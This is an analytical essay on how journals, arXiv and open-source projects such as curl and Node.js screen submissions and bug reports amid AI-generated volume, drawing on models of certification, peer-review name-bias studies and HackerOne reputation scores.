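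Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people in 31 countries who had experience of code review, and the answers suggest that newcomers can win reviewers' trust faster than by building a long record. When a newcomer submits AI-written code, respondents put more weight on visible participation in the current review than on the newcomer's profile alone. They wanted a limited change with a reason for it, evidence of testing, answers to their questions, and someone who would maintain the code after the project accepted it. But this is what reviewers say they do in hypothetical cases, and a newcomer can answer questions only after a reviewer has opened the submission and asked them.

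Limiting how much each person may send would reduce the number of submissions directly. On 1 October 2026, the preprint server arXiv imposed a limit of two submissions per person per month, and *The Accounting Review* allows each author eight new submissions in any 24 months. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026) argues that such a quota also makes authors do some of the sorting that an editor would otherwise attempt from their names, because authors who know which of their manuscripts are better have to choose among them. In the invented queue, if each unknown reporter could send only one report in three and always picked the best, the 270 reports would fall back to 90 without the loss of a valid one, provided nobody had more than one valid report to send. The quota fails if reporters can't tell their good reports from their bad ones or can open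 more accounts.

### What a certificate is worth when most papers go unread

An unknown author can also gain standing through *certification*, a public mark, such as journal acceptance, that shows the work has passed an evaluation. But journals have queues too, and the value of their certification depends on what they do with the papers their reviewers never reach. *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (Fourie, 2026) compares rejecting those papers unread with using a faster but fallible tool to check them.

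In Fourie's model, a share π of papers are good, meaning they would pass a careful expert review. Reviewers check a share *p* of submissions, chosen at random, and judge them without error. Readers see whether a paper has the certificate, but not whether a reviewer or the tool approved it, and they don't know whether an uncertified paper was ever submitted. They value a paper at the probability that it is good. The value of certification is then the share of good papers among certified papers minus the share among uncertified ones.

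If the journal rejects what it cannot review, every certified paper is good. The uncertified pool contains all the other papers, a fraction 1 − π*p* of the total, and π(1 − *p*) of these are good papers that no reviewer reached. The value of certification is therefore

1 − π(1 − *p*)/(1 − π*p*) = (1 − π)/(1 − π*p*).

Under both policies, if good papers get the certificate with probability *x*, bad ones with probability *y*, and all papers with probability *m*, the gap is π(1 − π)(*x* − *y*) / [*m*(1 − *m*)]. The difference *x* − *y* is larger when the policy separates good papers from bad more accurately. The denominator depends on how the policy divides papers between the pools.

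In Fourie's running example, reviewers check a quarter of the papers, and the tool passes 75% of the good papers it screens and 20% of the bad ones. In a batch of 2,000 papers, 400 of them good, reviewers check 500 and approve the 100 good ones. If the journal rejects the rest, 300 of the 1,900 uncertified papers are good, or 16%. If the tool screens the rest, it passes 225 more good papers and 240 bad ones, so 325 of the 565 certified papers are good, as are 75 of the 1,435 uncertified ones. The table also gives the results for a batch in which 60% of the papers are good.

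| Good papers in the batch | Papers that reviewers do not reach | Good share of certified papers | Good share of uncertified papers | Value of certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Rejected | 100% | 15.8% | 0.84 |
| 20% | Screened | 57.5% | 5.2% | 0.52 |
| 60% | Rejected | 100% | 52.9% | 0.47 |
| 60% | Screened | 89.0% | 24.9% | 0.64 |

Rejection always keeps bad papers out of the certified pool, but once good work is common, a certificate is worth less under rejection than under the tool. By then more than half of the uncertified papers are good, so lacking a certificate counts little against a paper and having one adds less. The two policies give equally valuable certificates when 41.0% of papers are good, and a better tool lowers that share. A tool that let no bad papers through would give the more valuable certificate at any share of good work, while a sufficiently poor one never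 would.

Fourie does not recommend that journals maximise this value. It measures what a certificate is worth to an author who has one, and many authors would accept a less valuable certificate for a better chance of getting it. Suppose 20% of the papers in a batch are good, and an author thinks hers has a 20% chance of being one of them. If the journal rejects what it can't review, she has a 5% chance of a certificate worth 0.84, which gives an expected value of 0.042. If the journal uses the tool, she has a 28% chance of a certificate worth 0.52, and the expected value rises to 0.148.

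The case for screening also weakens if authors can take their rejected papers to another journal. The good ones may be certified there and leave the uncertified pool, so a missing certificate would again be a bad sign. The model doesn't predict which way AI will push journals. More submissions reduce *p* unless reviewing capacity also grows, but π could fall if AI adds many weak papers or rise if it helps authors finish sound projects they couldn't have completed before.

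Another reason to keep bad papers out is that they can drive genuine authors away when submission is voluntary. Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, model a journal whose reviewers sometimes endorse worthless papers and whose readers value its endorsement according to the share of endorsed papers that are genuine. If 90 of 100 endorsed papers are genuine and a third of the genuine authors stop submitting, the share falls from 90% to 60 out of 70, or 86%. The endorsement is then worth less, which gives other genuine authors a reason to leave. Bichler and Gopal show that this can end in a stable collapse, in which no genuine author takes part, and that participation can disappear abruptly once endorsed junk exceeds a certain amount. Fourie's main results don't cover this danger because they assume a fixed batch of papers.

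### What affiliation is worth without a certificate

When a paper has no certificate, readers still see where its author works. Fourie therefore adds two groups of authors with different shares of good papers and asks how differently readers rate the two groups' uncertified papers. Neither the reviewers nor the tool has access to an author's group, so the analysis excludes the effects of authors' names that experiments have found in peer review.

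When good papers are a minority in both groups, affiliation makes more difference if the journal rejects what it cannot review than if it uses the tool. Suppose 20% of one group's papers are good and 30% of the other's. Under rejection, an uncertified paper has a 15.8% chance of being good if it comes from the weaker group and 24.3% if it comes from the stronger, a gap of 8.5 points. With the tool, the chances are 5.2% and 8.6%, a gap of 3.4 points. Under rejection, a missing certificate often means only that no reviewer saw the paper, so readers rely on the affiliation. The chances are low for both groups with the tool because a missing certificate is then strong evidence against the paper.

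The result reverses for two strong groups. With shares of good work at 80% and 90%, the gap is 12.1 points under rejection and 19.6 with the tool, because the bad news lowers both groups from a high level and lowers the weaker one further. To find where the switch happens, Fourie takes the geometric mean of the two groups' odds of good work and converts it back into a share. Here the odds are 4 and 9, the geometric mean is 6, and the share is 6/7, or 86%. In the running example, the tool produces the wider gap when this share is above 71.1%, and rejection does when it is below. The threshold is above 50% for any tool that tells good papers from bad, so rejection always produces the wider gap when the two groups' shares of good work add up to less than 100%.

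Certified papers show the opposite pattern in the weak groups. If the journal rejects what it cannot review, every certified paper is good, and readers learn nothing more from affiliation. With the tool, a certified paper has a 57.5% chance of being good if it comes from the group at 20%, and 69.9% if it comes from the group at 30%. Under strict review, the few outsiders who get through therefore no longer depend on their affiliation, while the rest depend on it more. Reviewers reach only a quarter of the papers in the example, so three in four good papers from the weaker group stay uncertified.

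Fourie notes that despite these gaps, affiliation is exactly as informative under both policies when measured in odds, because a missing certificate multiplies both groups' odds by the same number. Each group's average value across all its papers also stays the same, since the policy only shifts value between the group's certified and uncertified papers. But for an author with one paper, it matters a great deal whether that paper is certified.

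### When authors can run the journal's tool

So far, the model has held the tool's error rates fixed. But authors can run many of the same checks before they submit, and the tools are already on the market. In August 2026, Refine, an AI referee built by economists, announced partnerships with two leading economics publishers. Running such a tool only on papers that reviewers have already accepted changes nothing in the model. But if a journal uses the tool to decide on unreviewed papers, authors have a reason to prepare for it.

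Fourie lets an author see the tool's verdict in advance and fix whatever it flags at a cost κ. The fix makes the paper pass but leaves its quality unchanged. Under rejection, the fix is useless because reviewers still judge quality and nobody looks at the other papers. With the tool, the fix helps when the paper goes to the tool instead of a reviewer, which happens with probability 1 − *p*. If certification is worth *V* and displaying the certificate requires a fee *f*, the expected gain from the fix is (1 − *p*)(*V* − *f*).

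This gain is the same for good papers and bad ones. If it exceeded κ, every author whose paper had failed would pay for the fix, and if it fell short, none would. Some can pay while others don't only if the two are equal, which means

*V* = *f* + κ/(1 − *p*).

If there is no fee, getting past the tool costs 0.3, and reviewers reach a quarter of the papers, the certificate is worth 0.3/0.75 = 0.4. The tool's accuracy does not appear in the formula. As long as some authors pay to get past the tool and others don't, that cost determines the certificate's value.

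If the fix is cheap enough, everyone buys it and the tool passes everything. The value of the certificate then falls from 0.52 to 0.25 in the batch where 20% of papers are good. It rises slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67, in the batch where 60% are good, because the tool no longer fails good papers by mistake. Rejection now gives the more valuable certificate whenever fewer than half of all papers are good. Previously, the threshold was 41%. A journal that adopted the tool because it performed well in trials could therefore have done better with rejection. When Refine announced its partnerships, Luis Garicano, an economist whom Fourie quotes, predicted that the tool "will find nothing new" because papers will already have been through it.

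The formula for *V* holds only if the fix is equally hard for every author. If it were easier for good papers, as education was for Spence's more able applicants, their authors would be more likely to make it, and passing the tool would still be some evidence of quality. If it were easier for bad papers, perhaps because their authors had fewer scruples about hiding a flaw, passing could become a sign of low quality.

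## Peer review: names, institutions and endorsements

Reviewers often know where an author works, although Fourie's model assumes they don't. Even at journals that hide authors' names from reviewers, the editor who decides whether to reject a paper without review usually knows who wrote it. In *single-blind* review, the reviewers know too. In *double-blind* review, authors and reviewers aren't supposed to know each other's identities, but many authors post a preprint before they submit, and a reviewer who searches for the title will find their names. Preprint servers also consider who the author is when they decide whether to accept a paper.

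### The same papers under different names

In *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, Peters and Ceci (1982) took 12 published articles by psychologists at prestigious American departments, replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones, and resubmitted each article to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. Editors or reviewers recognised three of them. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, often for what the reviewers called serious flaws in method.

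The result is weaker evidence about the effect of names than it looks, because nobody resubmitted the articles under their original names for comparison. The journals rejected about 80% of submissions. If each of the nine articles had an 80% chance of rejection regardless of the name on it, there was a 44% chance of eight or more rejections. Inconsistent reviewing alone could explain the outcome.

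In *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) compared the two kinds of review at WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining. Each of 500 papers went to two reviewers who could see the authors and two who couldn't. Seeing the authors multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation by 1.63 if one of them was famous, by 1.58 if they came from a top university and by 2.10 if they came from a top company. A paper with a 25% chance of a favourable recommendation from a blind reviewer would have a 35% chance with a famous author's name on it, and 41% with a top company's.

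Huber and colleagues (2022) found a much larger effect in *Nobel and novice*, although they tested only one finance paper. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, had written it with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher, so they could show reviewers either name or neither. They invited more than 3,300 researchers to review it. Among those who did, 23% recommended rejection when they saw only Smith's name, 48% when they saw no name and 65% when they saw only Inoua's. Few authors have a Nobel prize, so this result is closer to the largest effect a name can have than to the usual one.

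A well-known name also attracts reviewers. More researchers agreed to review the finance paper when the invitation named Smith. At WSDM, reviewers who could see who wrote each paper volunteered for 22% fewer papers than blind reviewers did, and they favoured papers from top institutions. Now that reviewers are hard to recruit, an unknown author may have trouble getting a careful reading.

A reviewer with only a rough impression of a paper may be right to give the author's name some weight, for the same reason as a maintainer with a long queue. But an editor asks for reviews to learn more than the name can tell them. Suppose a paper has a 20% chance of being good, or odds of 1 to 4, and the author's record justifies doubling the odds to 1 to 2, or 33%. If two reviewers and the editor each double the odds because of the name, and the editor treats the three judgements as independent, the editor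 counts the same evidence three times and the odds reach 2 to 1, or 67%.

### Findable authors at ICLR 2026

*Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, uses ordinary reviews instead of an experiment. It analysed 18,789 rated submissions to ICLR 2026. The conference uses double-blind review but lets authors post preprints, so some submissions were easy to trace to their authors and others were not. The study classed a paper as open if a version was on arXiv before reviewing began on 10 October 2025, and as blind if none appeared there until after the decisions on 25 January 2026. Of the 13,726 submissions that received a decision, 5,189 were open and 6,700 were blind. The study excluded the other 1,837, which appeared on arXiv between those dates.

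To measure standing, they sorted institutions into ten tiers, from the top ten universities in the QS world ranking down to those ranked below 1,000 or not at all. A language model placed companies in the same tiers. They then calculated how much a paper's average rating, from 0 to 10, rose with each tier.

| Whose institution counts | Rise per tier, blind | Rise per tier, open | Difference | p-value |
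|---|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.007 | 0.306 |
| Author at the highest-tier institution | 0.057 | 0.072 | 0.015 | 0.041 |
| Average of all authors | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.021 | 0.008 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups of papers had the same slope. Ratings rose with standing in both groups, and more steeply when reviewers could find the authors, but the difference for first authors could easily be due to chance. Running three tests also makes it more likely that at least one difference will appear by chance. After a standard correction, which multiplies each p-value by three, only the result for the average of all authors stays below the usual limit of 0.05.

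The effect is small. Over the nine steps from the bottom tier to the top, the extra slope adds 0.06 to 0.19 points. Reviewers at ICLR can give only even scores, so this is equivalent to between one reviewer in 30 and one in ten choosing the next score up. Most of the advantage remains when the authors are hard to find. When tiers are based on the average of all authors, top-tier papers scored about 0.45 points above bottom-tier ones in the blind group and 0.64 in the open group. Zhao and colleagues attribute the blind group's gap to the content of the papers, although some reviewers may have guessed the authors from the topic, the writing or the size of the experiments.

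In their model, visible names move an advantage from one author to another. A reviewer who doesn't know an author's standing π treats the author as average, with standing π̄. A reviewer who does know it adjusts the rating, so that opening the review changes it by

Δ = γ(π − π̄),

where γ is the difference between the two slopes. With γ at 0.021 and an average author in the fifth tier, a top-tier author would gain 0.08 points and a bottom-tier author would lose 0.11.

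Such small shifts matter mainly near the border between acceptance and rejection. Among open papers, each step up in the tier of the best-placed author went with a 2.5-point rise in the percentage of papers with an average rating of at least 4.5. The rise was 0.2 points for an average of at least 2, and 0.3 points for at least 7. Standing therefore made little difference to papers that were clearly good or clearly bad. This pattern could appear even if reviewers were no more open to influence when they were unsure. Ratings cluster near the border, so raising every paper's rating by the same small amount would also move the most papers past a threshold there.

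The main weakness of the comparison is that authors chose whether to post a preprint. Those who did came from higher-ranked universities, with an average QS rank of 343 against 427 for those who didn't. That alone wouldn't make the slope steeper, but a difference in which papers people posted would. If prestigious laboratories posted only their best work early, while other authors posted whatever they had finished, the preprints from prestigious laboratories would be unusually good and would get higher ratings even if no reviewer had looked up a name.

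Zhao and colleagues therefore describe their estimate as an upper bound, but the true effect may be larger. They know which authors reviewers could find, but not whether reviewers found them. If only a third of reviewers knew who had written an open paper, an average effect of 0.19 would mean an effect of about 0.57 on those who knew. A fault in OpenReview, the conference's review website, also exposed authors' identities in November 2025, while the papers were under review. Some reviewers of the "blind" papers could have known the names too, which would narrow the measured gap.

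An earlier study of five years of ICLR by Zhang and colleagues also points towards a smaller effect. Posting a preprint early made only a small difference to acceptance, and about the same difference for authors of high and low reputation. Zhao and colleagues cite this result in support of their method, since it suggests that preprints don't distort the comparison much. But if findable names helped prestigious authors at the expense of others, early posting should have helped the prestigious ones more. The ICLR reviews are compatible with a modest advantage for well-known institutions, but selection could account for most of it.

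None of these studies shows that the growth in AI-assisted papers has made reviewers rely more on names. The older experiments all predate ChatGPT, and the ICLR study covers a single year. Testing this would require comparing the slopes at the same conference before and after the growth, much as Galdin and Silbert compared job applications. Reviewers with less time per paper could plausibly rely more on names, but so far this is only an inference.

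### AI reviewers and famous authors

Zhao and colleagues also had five language models rate 600 of the ICLR submissions, chosen to cover the full range of human ratings. Each model rated every paper under four conditions. In one, it received no information about the author. In the other three, a line described the author as a less established researcher with limited prior publications, as a mid-career researcher, or as a senior one "well known in the field, with over 100,000 citations". The paper and the rest of the instructions stayed the same.

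Four of the five models, all but GPT-5.6 Sol, scored the same papers 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when the author was famous than when the author was less established. The difference was 0.5 points for Claude Opus 5.

Giving the models more of each paper to read did not remove the preference. Averaged over the five models, the gap was 0.39 points with only the abstract, 0.32 with the abstract and introduction, and 0.32 with the full text. However, Zhao and colleagues report a gap of 0.18 elsewhere for what should be the same set-up as one of those that gave 0.32. They don't explain the discrepancy, so the size of the effect is less clear than its direction.

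A few tenths of a point also make more difference in a model's scores than in a person's, because the models used less of the scale. Human reviewers' average scores for the weakest and strongest groups of papers were 3.7 points apart, at 2.7 and 6.4. The models' averages for the two groups were at most 2.2 points apart. A half-point bonus would equal 14% of the human gap but at least 23% of a model's.

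The manuscript never changed, so differences in quality can't explain these results. That removes the main weakness of the ICLR comparison, but only for language models. Zhao and colleagues treat the two studies as a single line of evidence about reputation, which overstates what the second shows. The models may have learned to associate fame with quality from human writing, and would then show the preference whether or not reviewers at ICLR did. They were also given a blunt statement about citations, whereas a human reviewer would have to look up a name and recognise it. The experiment with the finance paper is better evidence about people because it used human reviewers and kept the manuscript fixed, although it tested only one paper and an extreme contrast.

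Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found further evidence of this preference in AI reviewers. In *When AI reviews science*, they tested two models on papers submitted to ICLR 2025, and both favoured prestigious institutions over unknown ones.

Automated review could therefore preserve the reliance on names even after removing the main excuse for it. Human reviewers rely on names partly because they lack time, but a model can read every paper in full and may still rely on names. Human reviewers also differ in whom they admire, so an author underrated by one may do better with the next. If many journals used the same model, the author would face the same preference at each of them.

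Hiding authors' names is easier when the reviewer is a model, because a journal can delete the author line before the model sees the paper. A human reviewer who pastes an anonymous manuscript into a chatbot also withholds the names, even if unintentionally. But a model that can search the web may find the preprint, and one trained on the preprint may already associate the text with its authors.

### Who may post a preprint

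Preprint servers rely on an author's standing more openly than journals do. arXiv, the largest in physics, mathematics and computer science, does not peer review papers, but volunteer moderators look at them before they are posted. Its founder, Paul Ginsparg, told Singh (2025) in an interview for the research institute Data & Society that this filter was less "peer review" than "career review". An experienced moderator could usually judge a paper at a glance, because they knew the authors, the subfield and its recurring arguments. Ginsparg said that this quick look doesn't work on AI-written papers.

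arXiv also requires people to have an *endorsement* before they submit their first paper in a subject area. For years, an email address from a known university or research institute was normally enough to get one automatically. Singh called such addresses "leaky signals at best", since former students and people with loose ties to a department or hospital may have them too. Chatbots had also started to recommend the shortcut. When Ginsparg's son asked one how to publicise a new theory of the universe, it produced a formatted paper with figures and references, explained how to submit it to arXiv and advised him to register with an institutional address. The exchange took less than five minutes and involved no physics.

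Singh suggested that every first-time author should instead need a colleague or co-author to vouch for the paper's reasoning. arXiv moved partway toward this in January 2026, when it stopped treating an institutional address as sufficient for endorsement, as Gault (2026) reported for 404 Media. For mathematics, arXiv's guide *Math Endorsement* now limits automatic endorsement to people who both have an institutional address and have co-authored an earlier arXiv paper that another author submitted. Everyone else needs a personal endorser.

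Endorsers must also have a track record, typically two to five papers posted in the subject area between three months and five years ago, according to arXiv's support page *How do I become an endorser?*. arXiv asks them to know the newcomer or look at the paper, and to refuse anyone who is unfamiliar with the basic facts of the field, but they don't have to check whether the work is correct. An endorsement is therefore evidence about the author more than about the paper, and it covers later papers in the same area that the endorser may never see.

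The argument for such an entry check is that it gives the job to somebody who can do it quickly. A thesis supervisor already knows whether a student understands the subject, while a moderator would have to read the paper closely to find out. The supervisor also has a reason to be careful, since arXiv can suspend a person's right to endorse. An entry check can stop only new authors, and Ginsparg told Singh in 2025 that the surge in submissions came mainly from them rather than from long-standing contributors.

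A year later, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, described a different problem. In a statement quoted by Gault, he said that "a relatively small proportion of authors" were submitting many low-quality papers and using up moderators' time, so other people's papers could wait days or weeks. Endorsement doesn't stop authors who are already endorsed. arXiv therefore introduced its monthly limit of two submissions, with no more than three under consideration at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the limit a stopgap and reported that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, nearly twice as many as two years before, and that they generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

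This limit relies less on reputation than any other arXiv rule, since a Nobel laureate gets the same two submissions as a student. It did not visibly reduce the load at first. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports 42,000 new papers in October, or about 1,350 a day, the same daily rate as in September. The number might have risen further without the limit. arXiv also wanted to share the moderators' time more fairly, which a monthly total doesn't measure.

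Avasthi (2026), a critic of the policy, pointed out that even rejected submissions count towards the limit. Avasthi argues that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how many hours volunteers can spare, when it should depend on how much science people do. Researchers who work with AI can get from a question to a result in days, so they would have to hold papers back. But if arXiv accepted more papers than its moderators could screen, the papers would either wait in a longer queue or go online unscreened. Readers would then have to sort the unscreened papers themselves, probably by name.

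arXiv now requires some papers to pass peer review elsewhere first. *Attention Authors* (2025) announced that, from October 2025, arXiv's computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review. In May 2026, arXiv added a one-year ban for authors who submit AI output that they evidently haven't checked, such as a paper that still contains a chatbot's remarks to its user. After the ban, arXiv will accept each of their papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has already accepted it, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'*. Both rules shift work from arXiv's moderators to journal and conference reviewers, who are also in short supply. They also remove the main advantage of a preprint, which is that people can read it before peer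 review is finished.

Independent researchers bear much of the burden of the endorsement rule, because a competent person may not know anyone who qualifies as an endorser. In January 2026, one of them complained to arXiv, disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation. The researcher also proposed a provisional route in which arXiv itself would review first papers from people without an endorser. arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions", according to the *Open Letter* (2026) that the researcher published in April. This is one side's account of one case, so it doesn't show how many sound papers the rule keeps out.

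People without contacts have to ask strangers for endorsement, and those strangers are also busy. At least one astronomer turns down every request for lack of time. The computer scientist Martin Monperrus gets more requests because of generative AI, and requires applicants to pass three tests, the first of which is having a LinkedIn profile with a verified identity. Endorsers now have the same problem as moderators, and some respond in the same way, by checking credentials before they look at the work. arXiv also tells applicants not to write to large numbers of endorsers at once. If one stranger in ten agrees, an applicant who writes to one a week will wait ten weeks on average before a moderator sees the paper.

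## Bug reports and code contributions: track records as entry conditions

arXiv's endorsers decide about newcomers one at a time. Some software projects instead use a score that a bug-reporting platform calculates from each person's earlier reports, and others keep a list of people they trust. Because these gates determine who may submit at all, they can save more work than reading known names first, but they do more harm when they keep out the wrong person.

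### What a false report costs

When curl receives a vulnerability report, someone on the security team first replies to confirm that a human has seen it. The team then investigates and either accepts the report or explains why not, according to curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. In 2025, Stenberg said the team had seven experienced maintainers and sent its first reply within an hour on average.

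The remaining steps take much longer. If the vulnerability is real, the maintainers judge its severity, write a fix, work out which release introduced the flaw and publish an advisory. They also give the vulnerability a CVE number, its identifier in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* that some reports describe a genuine flaw that poses no real security risk, which the team treats as "just a bug". These reports don't count towards the *confirmed rate*, the share of reports that turn out to describe a real vulnerability.

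A false report needs no advisory, but it can take just as long to assess as a real one. A working demonstration may be enough to confirm a flaw, but to rule one out, a maintainer has to trace the claim through the code, check whether the documentation already covers the behaviour, and consider whether an unusual use could still make it dangerous. In May 2025, curl received a report about its handling of HTTP/3, a web protocol, that included a demonstration and debugger output. The report named a function that did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was invented. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on it, as Brockmeier (2026) recounts in *Open source security in spite of AI*.

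Findings from a strong model also take hours to check. In May 2026, somebody with access to Anthropic's Mythos scanned curl and sent the team a list of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, the team agreed with one. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already mentions, and one was a bug but not a vulnerability.

A rejected reporter can also appeal. In December 2025, curl fixed a bug in how it checked security certificates for hostnames that begin with a dot, which the internet's normal naming system does not allow. The team decided the bug was too unlikely to cause harm to deserve a CVE number. The reporter took the case to MITRE, the organisation that settles such disputes. MITRE asked curl for its reasons in February, May and June before siding with curl on 24 June.

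### How HackerOne scores reporters

Many projects and companies, including curl and Node.js, receive vulnerability reports through HackerOne. The platform gives each reporter a score called *Signal*, the average reputation they have earned per report. NodeSource's *Understanding Node.js' New Signal Requirement for Security Reports* explains that valid findings raise the score and reports closed as spam or "not applicable" lower it.

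Suppose a valid report earns 7 points and a report closed as not applicable loses 5. Someone with five of each has earned 35 − 25 = 10 points from ten reports, so their Signal, the average per report, is 1.0. With four valid reports and six not applicable, it would be −0.2. A project that requires a Signal of at least 1.0 therefore requires at least half of a person's reports to have been valid.

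Because Signal is an average, a bad report lowers a newcomer's score more than a veteran's. A reporter with one valid report has a Signal of 7. One bad report reduces it to 1.0 and a second to −1.0, which locks them out. A reporter with 50 valid reports also has a Signal of 7, but could send 50 bad ones in a row before falling below 1.0. If that veteran started forwarding a model's findings unread, the threshold would take a long time to stop them.

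HackerOne introduced thresholds well before the current flood of reports. Its *Improving Public Bug Bounty Programs with Signal Requirements* describes four settings a project could choose from, ranging from no minimum to a strict one. Reporters below the minimum still got a few trial reports, and were allowed more if their work improved. At the time, 28% of reports on the platform were spam or not applicable, and 10% of reporters had sent half of those. If those reporters sent only bad reports, excluding them would have removed 14% of all reports and reduced the share of bad ones from 28% to 16%. A threshold is efficient when a few people send many of the bad reports and keep the same accounts.

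### Node.js closes the form to newcomers

Node.js normally received six or seven vulnerability reports a month. Between 15 December 2025 and 15 January 2026 it received more than 30, many of them poor, and its security team could not keep up. The project announced in *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) that reporters would need a HackerOne Signal score of at least 1.0. Anyone with a lower score could privately message the people who manage its security releases on the OpenJS Foundation's Slack.

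At first, people with no score could still use the form, so anyone with a bad record had a reason to open a new account. In August 2025, a participant on curl's mailing list had pointed out how easily people could reset a bad HackerOne reputation this way. On 19 February 2026, Node.js closed the form to reporters without a score and sent them to Slack as well. It gave no reason for the second change, but Friedman and Resnick's work on cheap pseudonyms would predict it.

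A newcomer can still earn a score by reporting flaws to another project on HackerOne, but if every project adopted the Node.js rule, nobody could earn a first score through the platform. The Slack route avoids this problem, but somebody has to read those messages too. Slack saves work only if having to find the right person and write to them deters people who would have carelessly filled in a form.

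There seem to be no public figures on how many reports Node.js received after the change, or how many were valid. Even with those figures, it would be hard to tell whether a drop in bad reports came from the threshold, the loss of rewards or better AI. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that the Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid for flaws found in Node.js, paused its payments in the spring, and that Node.js stopped offering rewards. The tools that reporters used were also improving.

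### How curl's confirmed rate fell and recovered

curl's experience is more informative, because its confirmed rate fell and recovered on the same platform. From the start of its bounty programme in April 2019 until October 2024, curl received 477 reports and confirmed 73 of them, or 15.4%, as Stenberg (2024) reported in *curl bug-bounty stats*. By July 2025 it was getting about two a week, and only about 5% of that year's reports had proved genuine. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, put the share of obvious "AI slop" at about 20%.

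Recognisable slop therefore explains little of the fall. Removing all of it would have raised curl's confirmed rate only from 5% to about 6%. The other three-quarters of reports were neither genuine vulnerabilities nor obviously AI-generated. Stenberg suspected that AI had misled many of these reporters too, and that they had hidden their use of it better.

Stenberg tried several remedies. He used a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI, but they soon stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public ridicule helped only a little. When he announced that curl would stop paying for reports at the end of January 2026, he wrote that HackerOne's reputation system and settings were "not sufficient". He thought money was a large part of the problem, since rewards ran from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. He decided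 against charging people to submit, partly because a fee would also keep out some who had found real flaws.

Paid rewards cannot fully explain the sharp rise in reports to curl. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source programmes that paid rewards, including Ruby, Rails and Node.js, and found that their report volume had stayed flat or fallen slightly over four quarters while curl's rose sharply. The comparison may have ended before the worst of the increase at Node.js. At Stenberg's 1 February talk at FOSDEM, an open-source conference, an audience member described a 600% increase in such reports at a project that had never paid for any.

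When curl ended the bounty, it also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub. On 4 February, Stenberg said early data suggested this "may not make much difference". Later that month, he wrote the inflow had "dried out substantially". But GitHub did not let the team publish invalid reports or label them as slop, so curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

After the return, the reports improved. On 20 March, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] March 20, 2026*, wrote that obvious slop was still less frequent than before the bounty ended. By mid-April, a new report arrived every 20 hours on average, which Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, called "a massive load of good reports". Four days later, Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, reported that 15–16% of reports were being confirmed, about the same as before the rate fell. Almost every reporter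 was using AI by then.

When asked what curl had changed, Stenberg (username bagder) replied that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". He also said that HackerOne had done "basically nothing new" that would explain the improvement, and maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js said their reports had improved too, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*. In an informal poll, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Django and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend. Some of these projects don't use HackerOne, so a change on the platform cannot be the common cause.

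But curl had stopped paying bounties, and the decline in slop afterwards suggests that this helped. Better tools are a more convincing explanation for the increase in *good* reports, because ending the bounty gave nobody a new way to find vulnerabilities. Both probably helped, but curl's figures cannot show how much each contributed to the recovery. The confirmed rate tripled without any new test of who the reporters were.

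### When most of the junk is gone

Curl's maintainers had more work even though a larger share of reports was confirmed. Stenberg estimated that reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate. In 2025, about 5 of every 100 reports described real vulnerabilities. In the time curl used to receive those 100 reports, it now received 200, of which about 31 described real vulnerabilities. Maintainers had about six times as many vulnerabilities to fix and nearly 80% more reports to reject (169 instead of 95), although many of the rejected reports identified bugs worth fixing.

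A filter that removed only false reports would not have relieved this pressure, so from 1 July to 3 August curl refused reports from everyone, regardless of reputation. Only customers with paid support contracts kept their normal service. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. One person wrote to his private address anyway, and he ignored the email. No new customers signed up for support to get round the pause. He did not yet know whether attackers had benefited but said he would be surprised if they had.

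The team had expected a wave of delayed reports in August. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026* that seven arrived in the first week, about the usual number, and that the team confirmed one minor vulnerability. This is good news for the maintainers, but its meaning for users is less clear. Some people who would have reported in July may have found nothing, while others may have found something and not come back to report it. Stenberg also belongs to security teams at other projects, which had no such lull in July.

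The load soon returned. The curl team paused its assessments for a few days to finish the 2 September release, which came with ten CVEs. It then went back to an "extensive" queue, mostly from Aisle, a company whose AI scanner the team already knew, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] September 5, 2026*. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. That release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. In a talk on 6 October, Stenberg said the slop rate was still low.

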